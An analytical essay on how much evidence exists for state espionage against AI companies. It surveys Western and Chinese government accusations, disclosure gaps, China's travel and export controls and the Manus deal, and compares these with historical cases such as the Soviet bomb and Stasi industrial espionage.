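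The Five Eyes security chiefs made their first joint public appearance in California in October 2023. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called the Chinese threat to innovation unprecedented and warned that AI would make China's hacking more effective. His Australian counterpart, Mike Burgess, described a foiled plot to place an academic in a leading research institution, but did not name the academic or the institution. The Five Eyes' June 2026 alert about online recruiters, which Canada's government also published, included no specific cases.

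The Dutch services provided more evidence in February 2024. They said "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored hacker had entered a small defence research network, and published a description of the malware so that others could look for it. Their case did not concern AI, but it shows that an agency can publish evidence without revealing all its sources. Germany's domestic service has relied on industry surveys instead. In a survey that the trade association Bitkom presented with the service in September 2025, 28 percent of affected companies blamed a foreign intelligence service, up from 7 percent two years before. The companies made those attributions themselves, and greater awareness probably explains part of such a large increase.

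According to Steptoe's summary of the FBI's 2026 video, the bureau's counter-intelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, said that spies now use AI-generated personas and target industries as ordinary as agriculture. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows how often spies target AI companies.

MI5's September claim is the most specific about AI. According to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), MI5 said that a China-linked institute had funded academic research on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it. If the academics were going to publish their findings anyway, Chinese intelligence mainly gained contacts and earlier access, but it gained more if the institute also saw work they didn't plan to publish.

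The Korea Daily is a weak source for this. The same article wrongly calls Jensen Huang the "former" chief executive of Nvidia and misreports an FBI figure. In April 2023 Wray told a House budget subcommittee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one, even if all those staff worked on China. The article applies that ratio to the entire American cybersecurity workforce, which has more than a million people. That would imply more than 50 million Chinese hackers.

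### Incidents and suspicious contacts

The only regular American count comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. It oversees companies and universities that the government has cleared for classified work, with about 13,000 facilities between them. Their staff report suspicious contacts, and the agency's analysts decide which ones were attempts by a foreign entity to get sensitive information or technology. IANS reported the latest totals:

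| | Previous report | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-contact reports | about 32,000 | just over 22,000 | down about 31% |
| Incidents identified | over 2,700 | about 2,900 | up about 7% |
| Incidents per 100 reports | about 8 | about 13 | |

The numbers of reports and incidents can diverge because they measure different people's behaviour. Suppose that 10,000 of the 32,000 reports concerned one mass-mailed invitation to a dubious conference, and that contractors' spam filters blocked it the following year. Reports would fall to 22,000 although spies had changed nothing. Incidents could meanwhile rise because foreign services tried harder, or because analysts cleared a backlog or began to count a long campaign as several incidents instead of one. Targeting may also have grown while staff became less diligent about reporting it. The totals don't distinguish between these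 explanations.

These counts also depend heavily on definitions. The agency's director, David Cattler, said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Another official, in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, gave a yearly figure of 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports" out of 30,000. The gap between these figures is several times larger than the rise from 2,700 to 2,900, so that rise is weak evidence that espionage is increasing.

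GAO, Congress's audit office, found in April 2026 that the agency was doing less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractor facilities. Its workforce was small, and its computer system lacked the tools to spot risks and regional trends easily. The agency might record more incidents simply by hiring more analysts.

Neither figure measures espionage against AI companies. Some AI developers do classified work and may be in the totals, but the published figures do not separate them from shipbuilders or missile makers. Developers without a clearance do not report to the agency (DCSA). The incidents are also attempts, not losses. In DCSA's figures for the previous year, the most common method was submitting a résumé, though some of those applicants presumably wanted a job. Approaches to experts were next at 21 percent, followed by the use of business relationships at 16 percent.

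### Government help for AI companies

At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials said that American counter-intelligence had not kept up. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed the shift of resources to counter-terrorism after 2001, which left fewer for tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Seth Jones, a former defence official, said that many US states were badly equipped to follow Chinese spying. Defense One's account of the hearing contains no new case of stolen AI.

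The witnesses were somewhat more independent because they no longer represented an agency seeking funds, but they still had policies to defend. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, criticised the Trump administration at the same hearing for loosening controls on chip exports to China.

The government had begun to respond seven weeks earlier. In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, the White House gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include:

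- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly attackers test a company's defences
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- physical and digital protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

Threat intelligence may be the most useful item, because a company cannot look for an intruder's server if only a spy agency knows the address. Help with vetting could catch a recruited insider whose CV looks perfect. But an innocent engineer could also lose a job over a secret file that neither the engineer nor the employer can examine, and the memorandum provides no way to challenge that outcome.

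Companies may decline the help, and nothing in the public text requires those that accept it to report a theft. A separate order also relies on cooperation, encouraging developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include data loss. No other public passage uses the term, though the classified annex may. Defense One noted that AI still lacked a dedicated counter-intelligence framework like the one that recent orders had created for quantum research.

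### Why thefts stay out of public view

In August 2026, American officials exposed QTFY, a hacking group that worked through a front company in Nanjing and included former members of China's military. Kapko (2026) reported in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that the group had broken into the Energy Department, NASA and other agencies. In September 2024, it used previously unknown software flaws to enter three of the Energy Department's national laboratories. On one day that year, its scanning tool processed more than two million tasks.

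The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019, so officials knew about the group for about seven years before they told the public. They may have had good reasons to wait, since watching a hacker reveals more victims than expelling one does. If another group had spent those years inside an AI company's network, the public record might not show it.

CyberScoop's summary line for Kapko's article describes QTFY's hackers as "undetected for more than eight years". That can't be right if the FBI was already tracking them in 2019. Eight years is how long the group was active, not how long it went undiscovered in a particular network after entering it (its dwell time).

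Measured dwell times vary widely. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the worldwide median at 11 days for 2024, but that figure includes ransomware gangs, which, unlike spies, announce themselves to get paid. Google reported in 2025 that suspected Chinese hackers using a tool called Brickstorm, whose targets included technology companies, had stayed for an average of 393 days. The Chimera group spent more than two years inside the Dutch chipmaker NXP. These figures exclude undetected intruders, so the true average must be longer.

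Evidence also disappears during a long dwell time. If a company keeps its network logs for six months and finds an intruder who arrived 13 months ago, it may never learn how the intruder got in or what they took during the first seven months.

A company that discloses a theft of its secrets may alarm customers, prompt shareholder lawsuits and show the thief how much it has discovered. It may also hurt its chances in court by casting doubt on whether it took reasonable measures to protect those secrets. When Google disclosed the 2009 intrusion, Adobe and a few other targeted companies also came forward, but most did not.

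Disclosure rules let AI companies keep many incidents from the public. The American securities rule on material breaches applies only to listed companies, and OpenAI was not one when a hacker got into its staff forum in 2023. The rule covers incidents on a company's information systems, so it does not apply when an engineer describes a training method to a handler in conversation. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, counts stolen model weights as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers has a broader duty to report stolen weights, but the reports go to regulators, not the public.

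**Spying by the United States and its allies.** NSPM-11 is a rare public order for American agencies to collect information on foreign AI, but it does not describe what they have collected. Most of what outsiders know about such operations comes from leaks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network. Spying by allies also gets little attention. Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defence secretary, said in 2014 that the French were probably the most capable thieves of American technology after the Chinese, but ODNI's 2026 assessment does not cover economic spying by allies.

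### What the missing cases do to the picture

Undetected, classified and undisclosed thefts make the threat look smaller than it is, while other gaps in the record make it look larger. The suspicion that starts an investigation may make the news, but the public seldom hears when the investigation finds nothing. Agencies that search hardest for Chinese spies will find more of them than of other countries' spies, and silence about spying by allies raises China's apparent share further. Old claims also keep circulating after the cases behind them have weakened, as Linwei Ding's case did when the judge overturned the espionage convictions.

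Nobody outside government can work out which effect is larger, so the public record can't establish whether many thefts remain hidden or nearly all the cases have been published.

Agencies also have their own interests. Wray gave his 50-to-one figure to the legislators who set the FBI's budget, and warnings about theft help those who want tighter export controls. But these interests do not always favour alarm. A government that is courting Beijing may prefer a quieter assessment, and an agency gains little from publicising thefts it failed to stop. Agencies also disagree at times, which a phrase like "US officials believe" conceals. According to The Korea Daily, CNN reported that they were divided over whether Alice Huang was a formal Chinese operative or a private citizen co-opted by the state.

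Court cases provide a partial check on intelligence agencies' warnings. The trials of Yanjun Xu and Kevin Mallory and the guilty plea of Jun Wei Yeo supported the agencies' descriptions of how foreign services recruit and steal. The agencies have done much worse at identifying individual scientists, as the collapse of the case against Anming Hu showed. Their claims about scale have not been tested in the same way, because a trial of one defendant cannot establish how many others there are. Their warnings about methods therefore deserve considerable trust even without published evidence, much more than their warnings about scale.

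Agencies could make the second kind easier to judge without exposing their sources. For example, the FBI could publish how many AI companies it notifies of a suspected state intrusion each year, and how many of them confirm that files were taken.

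## China's accusations against foreign services and its controls on AI staff

Chinese agencies also accuse foreign spies of stealing technology, and they publish about as little evidence as American ones do. Their most detailed accusations concern a defence university and a timekeeping laboratory, not AI companies. The best evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company comes from leaked American documents.

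### Two intrusions in Xi'an

Until 2022 China rarely gave details of specific attacks, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022). That September its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does defence research. SecureWorld (2022) reported that the hackers had allegedly used 41 tools and looked for network settings and "core technologies data". The centre also said the NSA had taken more than 140 gigabytes of data from targets across China, according to Cui's *Cyberattack on Xi'an university traced to NSA in US* (2022).

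SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* lists internet addresses, timing, keyboard input, human error and tools as the evidence for the attribution. According to the centre, 98 percent of the activity took place during US East Coast office hours, and the hackers took weekends and American holidays off. Most of the tools matched or resembled ones that a group called the Shadow Brokers had taken from the NSA and published.

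The tools are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone could have downloaded them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* notes that some researchers doubted the accusation for this reason. The hackers' working hours are stronger evidence, though outsiders have not seen the full logs. A security firm used the same kind of evidence to place the Chimera hackers in mainland China, so a reader who gave it weight in that case has reason to give it some weight here. The accusation belongs under "attributed by a government", and it is plausible because foreign intelligence services ordinarily target defence universities.

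In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. It alleged that the NSA had exploited a flaw in a foreign phone's messaging service to steal data from employees in 2022, then used 42 tools to attack the centre itself. The MSS did not name the phone's maker (Fortune, 2025). It warned that such an attack could cause power cuts and even failed space launches (Cui, 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*), but did not say that any had happened.

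China has also accused American hackers of something closer to economic espionage. In January 2025 its internet emergency centre said they had taken nearly 5 gigabytes of commercial information and intellectual property from an advanced-materials institute. The centre did not name the institute, so outsiders cannot ask the institute what it lost.

### Recruited scientists and AI data

The MSS regularly warns scientists that foreign services may try to recruit them. In August 2023 it described the case of a Chinese defence company employee surnamed Zeng, who had gone to Italy to study. An American embassy official allegedly befriended him over meals and trips to the opera, then offered him money and help with emigrating in return for military information. The case resembles the American cases of Jun Wei Yeo and Kevin Mallory, but those went through open courts, whereas Zeng's is based on the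 ministry's account.

The CIA openly seeks Chinese sources. In May 2025 it published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to get in touch. The MSS's general warning is therefore credible, even though outsiders can't check what happened to Zeng.

A Chinese conviction does not always establish that an accusation is true either. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage after a closed trial. The case meets the definition of "proved in court", but outsiders can learn much less from it than from Linwei Ding's trial, where they could read the evidence and watch a judge reject part of the prosecution's case.

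The ministry's 2026 statements about AI warn about what the technology could do. In September the minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. InternetUA reported that Chen also wrote that AI tools for gathering and analysing data could help foreign services collect trade secrets, but neither article describes a case of this happening.

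In June the MSS had warned developers about relay services, which resell access to foreign AI models through the grey market. The ministry feared leaks and illegal trade in data, according to Jiang (2026) in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. The risk is real, since whoever runs a relay can read the source code that programmers paste into it, but that data could be sold to criminals or competitors as easily as to spies.

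### Huawei and the American rule

In March 2014, The New York Times and *Der Spiegel* described Snowden documents about Shotgiant, an NSA operation against Huawei. The NSA had got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, read executives' email and copied source code for some of the company's products. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military and learning how to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy on the company's customers in other countries.

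These documents are the NSA's own, so they are stronger evidence than any government's or security firm's attribution. The operation also counts as "ordered". However, the documents are more than twelve years old and concern telecoms equipment. They do not show whether the NSA has since taken anything from Huawei's AI chip business.

The White House replied that the United States does not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. President Obama had put that principle into Presidential Policy Directive 28 two months earlier. Lawfare traces the debate to the 1970s, when Stansfield Turner, then head of the CIA, asked whether the agency should steal secrets for American companies and found little support.

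The directive forbids collecting trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but permits it for national security. An American agency may therefore steal a Chinese laboratory's training methods to judge what China's military could do with them, but not to help OpenAI. The published Huawei documents do not show the NSA passing secrets to a competitor, so they do not contradict the American position.

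That position is narrower than the law America applies to other countries' spies. Under section 1831, intending a strategic benefit to a foreign government is enough. If a Chinese officer copied an American router maker's secret source code to spy on its customers, the officer could be guilty even if no Chinese company ever saw the code.

On 8 September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that competition with China required different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector, according to MeriTalk. Three days later China's commerce ministry accused the United States of declaring Chinese companies in AI, chips and biotechnology "legitimate targets", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). MeriTalk's account of the speech does not contain that phrase, but Global Times' *CIA seeks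 to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) also reports Ellis as saying that information held by such companies can count as intelligence for the CIA. If so, both sides accept that the CIA wants the companies' information, and their dispute is about whether it may take it.

In the full Chinese text of its statement, the ministry accuses Washington of ignoring its own 2014 directive and a 2022 order that confirmed it. Spying on a company does not in itself break either rule. The ministry could have put more weight on an earlier interview, in which Ellis said the CIA's top priority was helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" (Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025)). The CIA can do that lawfully, for example by warning companies about hackers, but the purpose is close to the one the directive prohibits.

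David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, wants the ban lifted. In an October 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the United States puts itself at a disadvantage by abstaining, and proposed stealing from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only for designated frontier technologies. 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Chinese summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that the ban was still in force. It also quotes the former American diplomat Peter Chase, who objected that having officials choose which companies received the secrets would invite corruption. Cohen's call to lift the ban is modest evidence that the CIA takes it seriously, because he knew the agency from inside.

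### The Counter-Espionage Law and travel limits

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the new version took effect that July. The older law mainly protected state secrets and intelligence. The revision added other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. An unpublished training method or a market report on chip supplies could fall under this wording if officials decided it mattered to the nation.

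The revised law also covers cyberattacks on state bodies and critical infrastructure, and lets officers inspect the electronic devices of people under suspicion. Under Article 33, the MSS can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they might endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests once abroad, even when it doesn't suspect them of a crime.

The reported limits on AI staff may or may not rest on that article. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US government would detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. In March 2025 The Information, also citing unnamed people, reported that some DeepSeek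 employees could not travel freely and that its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, was holding their passports.

Chinese officials and managers at state-owned companies have long had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek, however, is a private company, and an employer that collects passports is not applying Article 33. The employer might be following an official's instruction or protecting its own secrets. The reports of limits at DeepSeek still rely on unnamed sources, and they don't show how common such limits are elsewhere.

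| Measure | What it rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wider definition of espionage; exit bans | Published law | In force since July 2023 |
| Advice to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources | Reported in 2025 |
| Passport collection at DeepSeek | Unnamed sources | Reported in 2025 |
| Exit bans on Manus's founders | Press reports | Reported from March 2026 |
| Order against Meta's purchase of Manus | Published order, without reasons | Deal unwound by August 2026 |
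| Export limits on 23 AI technologies | Published draft | Open for comment in October 2026 |

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding for users. Its developers started in Beijing and Wuhan, then moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and closed the Chinese operations. Meta bought the company that December for $2 billion.

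China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it was assessing Meta's acquisition of Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to reverse it.

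The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It was the first time China had used its 2021 investment-review rules to unwind a completed deal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note, says officials probably chose this procedure because export controls and data rules would not have let them undo a change of ownership, and a competition review would have required published reasons.

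Meta had already integrated the business, but by June it had cut operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that Manus said in August it would delete some users' data dating from Meta's ownership and return to operating independently. These steps cannot remove what Meta's engineers learned before the companies separated.

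### Export controls on AI

China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its export-control list in August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The change gave the Chinese government a say in whether the sale could include TikTok's algorithm.

A much broader draft followed on 16 October 2026. It would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) named Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size.

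The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the controls would apply mainly to what they keep private, such as unpublished training methods. It is less clear whether a developer would need permission to publish a new model, since a model is not public until someone releases it.

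The commerce ministry cited national security, but also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. A month earlier, Chen had warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security to justify technology controls. The US Commerce Department used the same justification in June 2026 when it asked Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most powerful models. It later lifted the restriction.

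### Espionage, emigration or bargaining

Fear of espionage best explains the reported advice against travelling to America. The CIA or FBI can easily approach a researcher at a conference there, and the fear is reasonable because American services have a record of recruiting people through invitations and paid reports. But holding someone's passport also stops them from taking a job abroad. The reports do not make clear whether DeepSeek returned passports for short trips or kept them from anyone who might emigrate. Knowing this would help identify the company's motive.

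Fear of espionage explains the Manus order much less well. Meta bought the company openly from owners who wanted to sell, so it had no need to steal the technology. Beijing was more likely worried about losing a promising company, its technology and its founders. The American Bazaar's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the government had been trying harder to stop AI founders from moving their businesses offshore. The reported exit bans also fit that explanation.

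The evidence that the order was a bargaining chip is weaker. The order came weeks before a high-profile summit, as Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) noted, and this timing has encouraged that view. But the review had begun in January, and Beijing did not trade the order away, since Meta went on to unwind the deal. Bargaining better explains the 2020 rule on algorithms, which appeared during a dispute over one sale. The 2026 draft could serve the same purpose later, because officials could grant or refuse each licence application as relations with Washington changed.

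None of these measures is evidence that a foreign service has stolen Chinese AI, any more than American export controls are evidence of Chinese theft. The measures may also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. After what happened to Manus, a founder has a reason to start a company in Singapore before developing any technology in China that Beijing could claim.

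## What earlier state espionage campaigns achieved

Historians can trace some Cold War secrets from the spy who took them to the laboratory or factory that used them, but outsiders can seldom do this for recent thefts. Espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by perhaps two years. It also made East German industry more productive than it would otherwise have been, though it did not close the country's gap with the West.

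### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British delegation. He worked on the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In October 1945 a detailed plan of this bomb reached Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. More than 70 years later, historians identified another Soviet spy in the American project, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

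Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, told The Independent that his scientists put aside their own design and copied the American one because they knew it worked. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken from scratch. The fullest explanation of why is in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi. Khariton said his team "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". The American plan described the explosive charges, but Soviet engineers had to work out how to cast them without flaws and fire them at the same instant. They also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

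Secrecy created extra work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues that the information came from spies, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them do their own research, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summary of David Holloway's history of the project.

The Soviet team saved effort mainly by concentrating on one material and one design, while the Americans had pursued several at once. Spies were only partly responsible for this. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and an official American report had disclosed that both uranium and plutonium were usable.

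The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program "about two years". American forecasts seem to support this. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that one from 1946 expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951, and the first test came in 1949. But the forecasters may have underestimated Soviet industry. Arthur Compton, a Nobel-winning physicist, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. The 1951 test of a lighter and more powerful bomb that Soviet scientists designed themselves is better support, though by then they had learned a lot from building the copy of the American bomb.

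Physicists and spies both have an interest in how historians divide the credit for the Soviet atomic bomb. In *The Khariton version*, the physicists Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that intelligence officers were responsible for it. Russia's foreign intelligence service later agreed that physicists did most of the work, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. This is stronger evidence than the physicists' own account because the service was playing down its predecessors' success.

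Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. These were genuine secrets, but they were "totally misleading", according to scholars cited in Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, and so of little use to the Soviets.

### Farewell and the copied IBM computers

According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up Directorate T in 1970 to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm called Line X. French intelligence recruited a Directorate T officer, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, who photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents on the programme. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an account by a former White House official, calls the Soviet effort "substantial and successful".

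The papers are very good evidence of what the KGB wanted and obtained, but weaker evidence of how Soviet factories used it. They also gave Washington a list of what Soviet buyers were looking for, which Weiss says the CIA used to supply them with flawed chips and defective plans. A thief who cannot ask the original engineers for help may not notice the faults until the equipment fails.

Soviet-bloc computer makers chose to copy IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes announced in 1964. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) report in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that East German specialists had taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including a 360, by 1970, and that the Dresden firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 machines a year by 1973. The Soviet Union and its allies built a family of working machines that could run programs written for IBM's computers, which saved an enormous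 amount of programming.

But IBM had started selling the 360's successor before most of the copies left the factory. Anyone who copies a finished product will lag in this way, because they cannot start until the original exists, and its maker keeps working in the meantime.

Memory chips were harder to copy. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi, the East German security ministry, for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip". Informants delivered samples and manufacturing information in 1988, but the request was only partly fulfilled, according to Stasi records. The historian Kristie Macrakis says that industrial espionage "hit a wall" with this project, according to an article reposted by OODA Loop. As in the later Samsung case, having a sample chip did not provide the skill needed to manufacture it.

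### What East Germany gained from its informants

Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson studied an unusually complete record of espionage. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the informant's code name and keywords for each. Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer. The most productive, "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344 items.

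The two economists estimated the effect in four steps:

1. They used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. An item could belong to more than one.
2. They estimated each sector's total factor productivity in East and West Germany, meaning the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.
3. They compared the number of items that arrived over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the productivity gap over the next three years.
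4. They adjusted for patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between sectors, and changes that affected all sectors in a given year.

In the 2017 version, each extra item per million euros of output was associated with a fall of about 5 percent in the ratio of West to East German productivity. A one-standard-deviation increase, or 1.4 items, was associated with a fall of about 7 percent. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports a similar figure from the published study, 7.3 percentage points.

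This correlation could arise even if espionage had no effect, for example if the Stasi sent its spies into sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only variation in espionage that the Stasi was less likely to have planned. One test relied on informants already in place in 1970, and another on productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both gave larger estimates than the main method. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which had not received the Stasi's information, and found no comparable effect on their productivity relative to West Germany's.

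The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version implies only about 6 percent. The estimated gain also rose, from 4.6 billion euros for 1988 to roughly 10 billion a year in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). Because both estimates roughly doubled, they are rough guides at best. Even the lower estimate of the gain is far above the foreign intelligence branch's reported annual operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks.

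Yet by the 2017 figures, West German industry was still almost three times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Espionage on this scale was worth more to East Germany than it cost, but it came nowhere near closing the productivity gap.

About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. West German productivity in that sector was 376 percent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been 562 percent higher in 1989. Espionage therefore slowed East Germany's relative decline in the sector it cared about most, but did not stop it. The overall result does not depend on this sector, since excluding computers reduced the estimated effect only slightly.

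Stolen information helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level, probably because engineers there understood what they received and had the equipment to use it. Each item had about six times the effect in these sectors that it had in sectors with a fairly large gap. In the sectors furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

From 1980 the Stasi graded many of its intelligence reports. The 2.8 percent of graded reports rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect, while those rated "average" had almost none. But reports with a low grade also seemed to help, and those marked "no assessment" seemed to do harm, which makes little sense and suggests that some of the detailed results are noise.

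Espionage also reduced East German patenting. An engineer who could order a Western design from the Stasi had less reason to develop one. Meyersson said espionage was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

The study has other limits. It covers only sixteen sectors and excludes the military and aerospace, where some of the most valuable secrets may have gone. Its productivity figures are later reconstructions from East German statistics. With one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the main model no longer passed the stricter of two significance tests, perhaps only because factories need more than a year to use what they receive. East Germany was also under a Western trade embargo, so it had fewer lawful ways to get technology than most countries have today.

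### Skill that nobody writes down

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer a general reason why stolen documents are less useful than thieves expect. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, symbols or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. A thief can copy explicit knowledge, but has to learn tacit knowledge from someone who has it or develop it again through practice.

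| Country | What its bomb designers started with | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | About 3 years |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's plan | 4 years |
| Britain | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs, and a manual written from memory | 5 years |
| Pakistan | Reportedly, a tested Chinese design | Several years to master implosion |

The British team had difficulty even though its members had helped to build the original bomb. They could list its components but did not know how to make all of them. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

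MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these times do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet and British teams also had to produce plutonium. Pakistan's experience partly answers this objection. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* cites news reports that China also gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs, yet this seems to have made little difference to Pakistan's speed. Iraq bought specialised machines and obtained relevant software but had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

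*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to match American fighter jets. In *War on the Rocks*, Gilli and Gilli point to software as one reason. At an error rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a fighter with five million lines of code would have about 29,500 defects to find and fix.

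Still, an imitator may benefit without matching the leader. An article in China-US Focus argues that copying American technology lets China save money and produce equipment faster, though it calls this an opportunity rather than a guarantee. Fighter jets are also an extreme case, since a small fault can ruin the whole aircraft. East Germany's gains came from ordinary industry, where a slightly worse chemical process may still be useful.

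Another reply is that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. Dennis cites PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that computers and commercial equipment have made bomb-making easier in the same way. They also note that, of the four countries that followed the United States in developing atomic and then hydrogen bombs, three moved from one to the other faster than it had. A team that already has the basic skills may have less to relearn for the next task.

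### How stolen AI compares

These cases suggest that theft helps most when the thief is technologically close to the leader, has skilled staff, and gets something that works without much adaptation. East Germany's stronger sectors met the first two conditions. The IBM-compatible computers met the third for software, because they ran the programs unmodified.

Model weights are much more like those programs than like a bomb plan, because a thief can run the model without knowing how its developers trained it. Soviet engineers had to learn to cast the explosive charges before they could build a working bomb from Fuchs's drawings. But a thief who relied on weights alone would, like Robotron, have a working product while a rival was already making the next one.

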